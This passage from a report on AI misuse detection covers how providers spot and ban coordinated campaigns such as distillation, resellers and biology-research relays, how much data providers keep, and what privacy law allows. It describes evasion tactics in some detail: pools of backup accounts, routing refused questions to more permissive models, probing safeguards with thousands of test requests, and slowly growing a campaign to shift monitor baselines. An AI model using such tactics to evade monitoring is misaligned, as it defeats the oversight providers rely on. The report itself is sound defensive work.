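The classifier did so well partly because Twitter ran it on old registrations, which the merchants could no longer change. Thomas and colleagues did not design it to stay accurate once merchants changed how they opened new accounts. An AI provider can likewise run each new detector over its stored records, as far as its retention terms allow, and should expect the first run to find more than later ones.

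Higher account prices most affect campaigns that send few requests from each account, which are the kind that volume limits miss. If an account costs $1.50 and lasts ten days, it would add only 0.05 cents to the cost of each exchange in Zhipu's pipeline, which put about 2,800 exchanges through each account in that time. It would add 2.7 cents to the cost of each request in Moonshot's relay, which sent about 55 requests per account over the same period.

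### What operators did after Anthropic acted

AI companies report similar reactions but give far fewer figures. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Anthropic describes the two pools as Alibaba's main routes to Claude, so the second may well have been ready before the ban. According to Khilar, the US agencies' advisory on distillation describes campaigns that switch automatically to another route when one fails.

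In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a dangerous virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the platform's relays, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

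The operator also set the platform to send other companies' more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would probably refuse. A count of dangerous requests to Claude would have fallen, much as fraud fell in American shops, while the research continued with other models.

When Zhipu gave up on copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, it turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker, including an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. A provider that protects its newest model also has to consider what its older ones can still do.

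This kind of displacement can still reduce harm, provided that the user can't get a tool as good as the blocked one elsewhere. In another of Anthropic's cases, a scientist studying bird flu used only its weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have given.

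Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to an opportunity rather than a ban, but the switch gives an idea of how fast a centrally run campaign can redirect its work. A provider that updates its detectors once a month will often be responding to what the operator was doing several weeks earlier.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the opponent already knows how the detector works. Operators can also learn this by trial and error. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Such tests are unusual traffic, so a provider that notices them may get some warning of a campaign.

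AI can also make adaptation easier, which lowers W in the game. GTG-20006, a hacking operation that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild it when they did. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, such attackers can now change their tools faster than defenders can write new detection rules. However, because this operator used Claude to rebuild the malware, Anthropic had a record of the rebuilding.

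These case studies cover only operators whom Anthropic recognised again after they adapted, which leaves out anyone who gave up after a ban or came back unnoticed. The case studies show that bans can fail quickly, but not how often they do.

### When a campaign becomes part of "normal"

An operator can also adapt to anomaly detection by imitating normal behaviour. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto examined intrusion detectors that watch the sequence of operations a program performs. They showed that an attacker who knows which behaviour a detector accepts as normal can sometimes carry out an attack without departing from it. Researchers call this a mimicry attack.

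Operators can also gradually raise the baseline a detector uses for normal traffic. Suppose a provider compares each week's requests on some topic with the average of the past month. If a campaign raises the number from 10,000 to 40,000 in one week, the jump is obvious. If the same growth takes many months, each week looks only a little busier than the month before, because that month already contains part of the campaign. A comparison with the previous year would still show a fourfold rise. Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues described this gradual method, known as a boiling-frog attack, in 2009 for detectors of unusual network traffic.

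Khilar tested the effect of gradual growth on the monitor that looks for groups of accounts with a shared topic. When the campaign arrived suddenly, the monitor's final version caught it in 98% of tests on the later weeks. When the campaign had grown gradually during the weeks from which the monitor learned, that version caught it in 32%. The detection rates of the other two versions fell from 89% to zero and from 80% to 2%. Khilar considers gradual growth the most serious threat to every detector in the study.

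A campaign that grows slowly shifts the monitor's baseline for ordinary traffic and raises the alarm threshold, which the monitor sets from past scores. Even with a long history, a few weeks of campaign activity can raise the threshold. If it has to be higher than 99% of past scores, for example, a campaign that was active in just two of the last 100 weeks can determine its value.

Keeping an older baseline helps somewhat. In an earlier test, one version of the monitor caught 95% of sudden campaigns and 12% of gradual ones. Comparing traffic with a fixed baseline from the early weeks raised detection of gradual campaigns to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%, against a target of 1%. Honest customers' behavior also changes, so an old baseline goes out of date. Khilar also tried to detect gradual campaigns from the growing gap between a fixed baseline and a recent one, but this worked only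 3% of the time.

Khilar recommends keeping fixed copies of the baseline and past scores to compare with the current ones, and checking how the threshold drifts. Comparing whole periods, such as this spring with last spring, would make slow growth easier to notice and account for seasonal patterns such as exams. Someone would still have to find out whether a rise came from a campaign or from a popular new product. When investigators confirm a campaign, the provider should also remove its accounts from the stored history and recalculate the thresholds. Otherwise the campaign's past activity will keep skewing the thresholds after the ban, making later campaigns harder to detect.

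Combining different kinds of signals probably protects better than any single baseline. Gradual growth may make a topic look normal, but it does not hide the links between accounts that share a payment card or alternate in their timing. Each added signal makes hiding harder because the operator has to evade all of them at once. As with false alarms, the signals have to be independent, since two topic monitors with baselines drawn from the same recent weeks can fail together.

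A provider can also use the operator's reactions as evidence. Khilar simulated slowing a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts took over its work in those weeks. An operator can't corrupt this comparison in advance, because the provider picks the weeks at random. When the suspected group held about half of the campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved the group's work to its other accounts. Campaigns that didn't move the work lost 40% of their output.

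Honest teams also shift work when some of their accounts slow down, and one such team set off the alarm in 82 to 98% of runs. The experiment took twelve weeks and slowed service for some innocent customers, so it seems best suited to groups that other evidence already links to misuse.

### What evasion costs the operator

If operators always adapt, a provider cannot judge its detectors only by how many accounts they catch. A better measure is how much the operator has to spend or give up for each useful result. A detector that catches nobody may still be worthwhile if avoiding it makes the campaign much less productive.

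Khilar trained a small model on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 school maths problems. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of them. Training on 3,000 requests from an easily detected campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The same number of requests from the most effective campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

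The hidden campaigns lost value because few prompts were both useful for training and indistinguishable from what ordinary people ask. When Khilar had a language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users, another program could still distinguish nearly all of the results from real messages.

This is good evidence that evasion can be a heavy burden on operators, but 42% is not a general limit. The experiment used one student model with 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and repeated the training only twice. The gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets instead of a live model, and a stronger writing model might have produced more convincing prompts.

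When Khilar used a student model that already had the skill, the model gained about ten points from only 100 prompts, whether or not the campaign had disguised them. Large AI companies train models that can already do a great deal, so some of their distillation may resemble this case more than the other.

Companies that relay their own customers' requests also avoid the shortage, because real users supply the prompts, but Khilar did not test such relays. How much an operator loses by hiding also depends on the detector. The campaigns had to evade monitors in small groups of accounts, and Khilar found no version of the monitors that worked reliably when campaign accounts were as rare as they would be at a large provider. An operator there might not need to hide as thoroughly, and might keep more than 42%.

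Other experiments have measured how evasion affects the accuracy of copied models and the number of accounts attackers need. As Khilar reports, Liu and colleagues found that choosing prompts to avoid their detector cut the copied model's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. An older detector, SEAT, forced attackers to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

At 1,640 requests a week, Khilar's plain campaign usually set off an alarm in its first week, but by then the student model had already gained 8.8 points. An earlier ban also raises the operator's cost per answer. Suppose an account costs $2. If it collects 1,000 useful answers before a ban, it adds 0.2 cents to the cost of each answer. If the ban comes after 100 requests, it adds 2 cents when all of them produce useful answers and 4 cents when half are disguise. The operator will still continue if each answer is worth more than its share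 of the account and request costs.

Cost is a less reliable guide when the misuse is dangerous. A distiller needs thousands or millions of answers, so a small extra cost on each one adds up. Someone seeking help with a weapon may need only a few, and a state laboratory can probably pay far more for each answer than a spammer can. In these cases the provider also has to ask how much dangerous help got through before it acted, and whether the operator then got the rest from someone else.

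## What privacy allows a provider to keep, read and share

Investigators must review old exchanges to find out how much dangerous help a campaign received. The provider may have deleted those exchanges, or promised the customer that nobody would read them. Network defenders have had a similar problem since websites and programs began to encrypt most of their traffic.

### Watching traffic without reading it

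A defender who cannot read an encrypted connection can still keep a *flow record* of it. The record lists the two network addresses, the start and end times, and the amount of data that went each way. Suppose an office laptop contacts an unfamiliar server every ten minutes all night and sends a few hundred bytes each time. Malware often produces this pattern when it reports to its controller, but some weather apps produce it too.

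The defender can also compare *connection fingerprints*. Before encryption starts, a program sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. JA3, a technique Salesforce engineers published in 2017, turns this list into a short code. Malware may have a code that no ordinary browser has. But unrelated programs built on the same encryption software share a code, so a match doesn't prove a connection between them, just as matching client settings don't prove a connection between AI accounts.

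Records like these can reveal a lot about people. In 2016 Jonathan Mayer and colleagues at Stanford published a study of volunteers' phone records, which contained no recordings of the calls. The records showed that one volunteer had spoken to a cardiology group, a laboratory and a pharmacy, and had called a hotline for a heart-rhythm monitor. Encrypted chats with AI models also leak information. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the size and timing of the packets in an answer could reveal whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering.

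An AI provider has to process the text of a request to answer it, so encrypting the connection does not hide the text from the provider. The limits on what the provider can do with that text come from the law and from its own promises about how long it keeps text and who may read it. The provider also has the equivalent of network flow records, which list the account that sent each request, when and where it was sent from, and its length. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics as "system data", separate from customer content, so a promise to delete content does not necessarily cover them.

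### What the companies keep

The table shows how long each company normally keeps prompts and answers. The Google column gives its 2025 terms.

| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
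| Ordinary API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days on the paid Gemini API |
| Zero data retention | No text, unless safety systems flag it | No text, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Cloud customers could apply for an exemption from abuse logging |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit on storing API customers' data, but some data can be kept much longer. For both API customers and consumers, Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. *How long do you store my data?* also allows it to keep a consumer's chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training on them.

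Anthropic's descriptions of its API terms do not quite agree. *API and data retention*, as it stood in December 2026, states that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Another description says content is deleted "within 30 days", which could include immediate deletion, so both statements may be true. But a monitor that needs a month of history would work only if the content were kept for the full 30 days.

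Even for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It deletes the text that no classifier flagged, which makes up most of the text in a campaign that splits its work into harmless-looking pieces.

### How the terms changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. By default, no employee can read the retained text. When a classifier flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they cannot alter records each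 access.

OpenAI took the opposite position from Anthropic in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text of exchanges on servers that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any alert. Even after an alert, OpenAI staff cannot read the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal.

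Anthropic moved towards the same design within weeks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, members of a group that includes the largest US banks helped define who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention until the system was ready.

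Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to know and can check what its staff were doing. But if the customer is a reseller or a campaign operator, the alert warns the wrong person. Under OpenAI's design, the provider at least learns that something happened.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model. Under one version, called Safety Retention, it may keep and read text flagged by its classifiers to investigate severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing. An honest company with a compromised account can accept these terms, but the notice gives a campaign operator time to leave.

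### Which detectors each arrangement disables

| What the provider has | What still works | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All text for 30 days | Nearly every monitor in this field, for recent traffic | Checking tips about older campaigns, and running new detectors on old text |
| Flagged text only | Classifiers that judge one exchange, and account linking by payment, address or timing | Adding up requests that looked harmless one at a time |
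| Scores and summaries, but no text | Searches for shared topics, and lists of the attack components each user has obtained | Reading the prompts behind an alarm |
| Text in each customer's own storage | Automated monitoring within one customer | Direct comparison of text from different customers |

Thirty days of stored text is not enough for Khilar's topic monitor, which compares each week with the four before it and so needs 35 days of traffic. The provider would have to calculate the monitor's topic fingerprints before deleting the text. Also, if a tip arrives in November about accounts that were active in August, investigators will find only the prompts that a classifier flagged at the time.

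Keeping numbers instead of text avoids part of the privacy problem, but it does not make the data anonymous. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings alone. Khilar's fingerprints add up many requests, which should make them harder to reverse, though less so for accounts that have sent only a few. A yes-or-no list like Magnet's reveals much less about most users, but an entry for a weapon component is sensitive even without the text.

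Campaigns are hardest to detect when requests are stored in each customer's own cloud. The monitoring in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* depends on storing and comparing requests from different users. If an operator divided an attack among twelve customers and each monitor covered only one customer's storage, each would examine only one piece of the attack. To compare the pieces, the provider would need to collect at least a score or an embedding from every customer's storage.

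Companies grant zero data retention only to customers they approve, so an operator cannot easily get it for many accounts. An approved customer with many users of its own is an easier route for misuse. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its rules, so monitoring falls to companies that may have little experience of it.

Hardware could eventually enforce some of these promises. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An analyst who cannot see the text behind an alert has little evidence for judging an appeal.

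### Clio: finding patterns without reading every conversation

A provider that keeps text still has to decide who reads it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which a model does most of the reading. Researchers use it to study how people use Claude.

1. Summarise. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
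2. Cluster. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. Suppress small groups. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a small cluster could identify someone.
4. Describe. A second model gives each remaining cluster a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Check. Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
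6. Limit access. Analysts get the clusters and their sizes but never the conversations.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a service with 200 million conversations a day would pay nearly $100,000 a day to analyze them all, so a provider would probably analyze only a sample.

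The 94% measures how well Clio sorts common topics, which gives little indication of how often it would find a campaign. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the system is not useful for rare behaviour such as a single case of extreme misuse. If a campaign has 300 conversations among 100 million and Clio samples one million, the sample will include about three of the 300. If those three formed their own cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove it, but they would more likely be grouped into a large cluster of ordinary programming questions.

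For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace a cluster back to accounts. Used this way, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject, though no single conversation broke the rules. Investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and banned them. Clio also led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone. It excluded trusted organisations with zero data retention from these searches.

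Safety investigators therefore have to give up the privacy protections that outsiders find most reassuring. Being one of many users does little to protect someone who uses Claude in an unusual way when the search is meant to find unusual accounts. The remaining protections are limits on who can run the search and a record of what they did with it.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups ask it questions, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. When these studies find misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team. The team should treat them cautiously, because *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". If the model is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one in nearly all of them.

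### How private are the summaries?

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the published clusters. They identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. A larger minimum would protect users better, but it would also hide small groups even more thoroughly.

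Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted conversations in their own copy of Clio, alongside invented medical chats. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of those medical chats. Automated privacy checks failed to detect major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because it samples conversations at random and does not publish the dates until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send Claude millions of requests. That volume could get some of an attacker's planted conversations into the sample, but it would not make the targeted conversation more likely to be included. If a study samples 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, that chance is one in 400. The attack is more worrying for a system that covers all traffic, as a safety monitor ideally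 would, if many people could see its summaries.

Some newer systems offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Urania, which Annamalai and colleagues mention as an example, uses *differential privacy*, which adds enough randomness to the results that including or excluding one person's data can barely change them. This makes published statistics much safer but also rules out finding a lone offender, so it suits research on how people use AI better than investigations.

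### A platform behind zero data retention

Anthropic discovered the platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, even though the platform normally sent their requests through American servers and a service with zero data retention. Zero data retention does seem to have limited what investigators could learn about the scientists' work. The blocked application for a virus research grant exposed the platform. The classifier had stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military research institute.

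The platform's developers had been less careful about their own use of Claude, which went through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service. They had Claude write much of the code that later sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, telling it that the aim was to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic could therefore learn how the platform worked, and it shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. It learned about the virus research partly from documents that Claude had helped to edit, which emphasised what the altered viruses could no longer do rather than the abilities they had gained.

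A second case is a stronger reason to keep text. A reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen customers. One customer used Claude to write a complete grant application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. If the provider had kept only flagged text, it might have had nothing to investigate.

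Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in a wider 30-day search of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. Most were civilian science, but some could also have served a weapons programme. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

The main argument for such a sweep is that a biology question seldom reveals its purpose on its own. Vaccine developers and weapons developers may ask for the same experiment, and a classifier strict enough to stop the weapons developers would obstruct the vaccine developers too. The institution, the sequence of experiments and the way a researcher describes them to superiors can help to tell the two groups apart. An AI company may have information of this kind that no government has. Anthropic mentions one researcher who asked Claude to keep the identity of toxins vague in progress reports.

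The loss of privacy falls mostly on people who have done nothing dangerous. A provider that starts a sweep from an institution treats everyone connected with it as worth investigating, including students and cancer researchers. These people may have told Claude about unpublished results or their own health. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its case studies because identifying them could endanger them. A leak or a careless report to a government could therefore endanger them too.

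Anthropic does not say how many efforts worried it, how many conversations people read, or how it chose the accounts. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether the sweep found enough to justify the intrusion. A narrower search would be easier to defend. It could start from accounts with a blocked request or a link to a banned reseller, have a model summarise their conversations, and let a person read only those that still looked dangerous. This would miss some of what a search by institution finds. A provider might reasonably accept the wider search for research that could start a pandemic, but it is hard to justify for ordinary breaches of the provider's rules.

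### What the law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Its preamble recognises preventing fraud and keeping networks secure as legitimate interests, as far as the processing is strictly necessary. A provider must also weigh those interests against the rights of the people concerned and delete the data when it no longer needs them. These conditions are much easier to meet for an automated search for payment fraud than for an indefinite archive of everyone's prompts.

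Monitoring prompts raises two difficulties that monitoring card payments mostly doesn't. First, prompts often contain information about health, politics or religion. A legitimate interest alone is not enough to process this information, and the provider also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. Second, when a business uses the API, Anthropic describes itself as a data processor, meaning it handles personal data on the customer's instructions. The contract therefore has to allow safety monitoring, or the provider has to justify the monitoring as its own separate use of the data.

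Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Some decisions are exempt, for instance when a contract makes the automation necessary, but the person can usually still demand human review. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the rule to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. The court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so an AI provider whose reviewer approves every ban in a few seconds might not satisfy a court either. Losing an AI account is usually less serious than losing a job, but a freelance programmer who depends on one could make a similar argument to the drivers'.

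American law leaves more to the company's own terms. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorised access to stored messages, but exempts access that the service provider authorises. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind, and how it applies to AI chats is unsettled. A company that reads text after promising not to could also be sued for breach of contract, or face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving its customers.

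Where the act applies, it is stricter about sharing messages. A provider may disclose their contents with the user's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The exception for rights or property fits illicit distillation fairly well, since the provider is the victim, but it fits a romance scam less well, because the losses fall on other people. A provider can share records without content, such as times and addresses, more easily with another company than with the government.

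Constitutional limits on searches bind the government, not private companies, so it also matters who starts a search. If an agency asked a provider to search a particular institute's accounts, a court might treat the provider as the agency's agent, and the evidence could become unusable in a prosecution.

### Sharing findings with other companies

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions from liability when they share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Each bank has to register with the Treasury's financial-crime agency, check that the other bank has registered, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. The agency has confirmed that the protection can cover information about the proceeds of fraud. So if money from a suspected scam moves through three banks, they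 can compare their records and reconstruct its route.

AI companies are not financial institutions, so they cannot use section 314(b). Their nearest equivalent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies, including from some antitrust claims, when they share technical signs of an attack with one another or the government. Before sharing, they must remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat.

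That law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress then revived it for short periods, first until the end of January 2026 and later until the end of September 2026. Before relying on it, a company has to check whether it is still in force.

Even when it is in force, it suits only some campaigns. The address of a server that controls malware is clearly a sign of an attack. A list of accounts that collected maths answers is harder to classify, and the prompts of a dating-app company have little to do with network security. For such cases, AI companies rely on their terms of service and voluntary agreements. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed one in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such an agreement cannot protect companies from a customer's lawsuit the way section 314(b) protects a bank.

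Providers can reduce the risk by sharing less. Two providers could check whether the same operator has accounts with both by comparing payment details or phone numbers, without exchanging their customer lists. A technique called private set intersection does this by revealing only the entries that both lists contain. Scrambling each phone number with a standard formula is not enough, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a single graphics card can scramble them all in seconds and look for matches.

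A match still shows only that the two companies share a customer. If they compare their full customer lists, most matches will come from people who lawfully use both chatbots. The companies would do better to compare only accounts that each has already linked to a campaign on its own evidence, and to record the reasons for each link so that either can withdraw an entry if an appeal succeeds.

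## Choosing between blocking, checking identity and banning

A detector might give an account a 10% chance of belonging to a campaign. Whether the provider should act depends on how much harm it would do by acting against a legitimate account, and how much by leaving a malicious one alone. Banks have a simple rule for this decision, but it needs some changes to suit AI misuse.

### The rule for payments

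Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C the cost of stopping a good customer, and L the loss from a missed fraud. Suppose that stopping a real fraud costs nothing. Blocking the payment then costs (1 − p) × C on average, and letting it through costs p × L. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

If C is €5 and L is €95, the bank should block any payment with more than a 5% chance of being fraudulent, even though most payments just above that threshold are legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

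*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that every alert costs the bank the same amount, because someone has to contact the cardholder whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The bank should then stop a payment when the chance of fraud is above that cost divided by the size of the payment. If contacting the cardholder costs €10, the threshold is 1% for a €1,000 payment and 50% for a €20 payment.

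Stopping an honest payment can cost the shop far more than it costs the card issuer. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that half of all wrongly stopped payments never go through on that card, and that the issuer loses a 1.75% fee on each of those. Stopping an honest €100 payment therefore costs the issuer about 88 cents on average, while the shop may lose the whole sale. The paper cites a 2015 estimate that wrongly blocked sales came to $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. The larger figure overstates the damage, since the shop keeps its goods and some customers pay another way, but an issuer that counts only its own lost fees will still block too many payments.

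The rule also works only if p is a true probability, and many detectors produce scores that only rank cases. Elkan derives a correction for the difference in base rates between the training data and the accounts being scored. Suppose the hypothetical provider, where one account in 2,000 belongs to a campaign, trains a detector on data in which half the accounts do. If the detector gives an account a score of 90%, the corrected probability is about 0.45%, far below a 5% threshold.

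### Putting a price on misuse

A bank knows roughly what it will lose if a payment is fraudulent because the payment has an amount, but an AI provider has no such figure for misuse. The loss from a scam falls on people the provider has never dealt with, and an answer about a dangerous virus might contribute to a catastrophe or have no effect. The loss also depends on whether the user could have got the same help elsewhere.

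As a workable substitute, the provider can sort misuse into a few severity classes and roughly estimate the harm of each relative to the harm of mistreating an honest customer. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary.

Besides blocking or allowing use, a provider can check a customer's identity or ban the account. Suppose an identity check does an honest customer 5 units of harm on average, and a wrongful ban does 100. Let p be the probability that the account is being misused, and L the expected loss from that misuse if the provider does nothing. A ban prevents all of the loss, while a check prevents 80% of it because some malicious operators pass. A check is better than doing nothing when p × 0.8L is greater than (1 − p) × 5. A ban is better than a check when the extra loss it prevents, p × 0.2L, is greater than the extra harm to honest customers, (1 − p) × 95.

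| Kind of misuse | Loss if the provider does nothing | Check identity above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling access to ordinary users | 100 | 5.9% | 83% |
| Running a scam | 1,000 | 0.6% | 32% |
| Breaking into hospitals | 10,000 | 0.06% | 4.5% |

If the provider could only ban an account or do nothing, it would have to ban every account with more than a 9% chance of belonging to a scammer. Because it can also check identity, it can hold off until that chance reaches 32%, which spares many honest customers a ban.

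The last row is harder to accept because, at 4.5%, about 21 of every 22 people banned near the threshold would be innocent. The calculation still supports banning them because it weighs their losses against the benefit to hospital patients, but that doesn't help an innocent person whose business has lost its software. A provider could reasonably refuse the dangerous requests and leave the account open.

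The threshold for a check in that row is 0.06%, barely above the hypothetical provider's overall base rate of 0.05%, so almost any suspicion would justify a check. When the stakes are that high, it is simpler to check everyone who wants the dangerous ability. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology, where its classifiers could not reliably identify a user's intent. It now believes the only safe way to offer such abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

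### From watching an account to banning a group

| Response | Evidence needed | Harm if the customer is innocent | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A weak sign, such as matching client settings | Some loss of privacy | Nothing |
| Slow down | Several weak signs, or unusual volume | Software runs late | Little at first, since services slow down for many reasons |
| Refuse one request | A request that looks harmful in itself | One failed task | Which request failed, and when |
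| Ask for proof of identity | Signs of resale or a false location | Delay, and a lockout for anyone who cannot pass | That the account is under suspicion |
| Restrict models or features | A risky subject, or an account with no history | Worse tools for legitimate work | Which abilities the provider protects |
| Ban one account | Strong evidence of misuse by that account | Loss of access, and perhaps of income | That the account was caught |
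| Ban a linked group | Strong evidence of misuse, and of each account's link to it | The same loss for every wrongly linked customer | That the provider found the connections |

A group ban needs evidence of what the accounts did as well as who runs them, because having several accounts doesn't always break a service's terms. Hou and colleagues examined the terms of 62 AI services and found that only 35 restricted using multiple accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances.

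Slowing accounts down is most useful against distillers, who need many responses, but it hardly hinders someone who needs a single dangerous answer. The limit has to apply to the whole group of linked accounts, since a campaign can otherwise move the work to its other accounts.

Refusals give an operator the quickest feedback, as with the AI company that tried more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning. Delaying a refusal could hide how the detector works, but the provider would be giving dangerous help in the meantime. The provider can instead refuse the request at once and decide what to do about the account later.

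A provider can restrict what new accounts do without accusing any of them of misuse. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning builds on, because distillers often did this to extract the reasoning. New customers lose some flexibility, but Anthropic doesn't have to decide which of them are distillers.

### What extra checks did to card payments

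Since 2020, European law has required *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments, which means the payer must confirm the payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code on a phone. Banks may skip this check for some payments, including online payments of up to €500 that they judge to be low-risk. A bank that skips it is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it has good reason to choose carefully. AI providers have less of this incentive because they seldom have to compensate the victims of misuse when they skip an identity check.

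According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, card fraud rates within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were twice as high in 2024 without the identity check as with it. For payments to recipients outside the area, they were three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

These differences do not measure the effect of the check exactly, because banks choose which payments to check. For bank transfers, fraud was higher among the checked payments, probably because banks check the riskier ones. For card payments, the unchecked group includes many contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is rare, so the check may reduce fraud in online payments by more than the observed factor of two.

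EBA (2025) also reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require the check. But fraud there was high even among checked payments, so the missing requirement explains only part of the gap. A comparison over time gives a smaller effect. Vixio's *SCA Win?* reports that as French banks introduced the checks, the fraud rate on remote payments fell 14%, from 0.174% in 2020 to 0.149% in the first half of 2021. Online shopping was also changing quickly during the pandemic, which may have affected both figures.

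The identity check confirms that the account holder is making the payment, so it doesn't help when a criminal has tricked the account holder into making it. Such deception accounted for 74% of bank-transfer fraud by value in 2024.

Honest customers also abandon purchases when asked to prove their identity. Ravelin's *One fifth of payments sent to 3D Secure are lost* reports that even banks with modern app-based checks lost 19% of the payments they sent for checking. Ravelin sells software to reduce such losses, and its figure seems to predate the full European requirement. Out-Law's *E-commerce transactions stall when customers asked to authenticate* reports that Microsoft's research also found that authentication requests could put customers off. No official figure for abandoned purchases is available to compare with the fraud rates.

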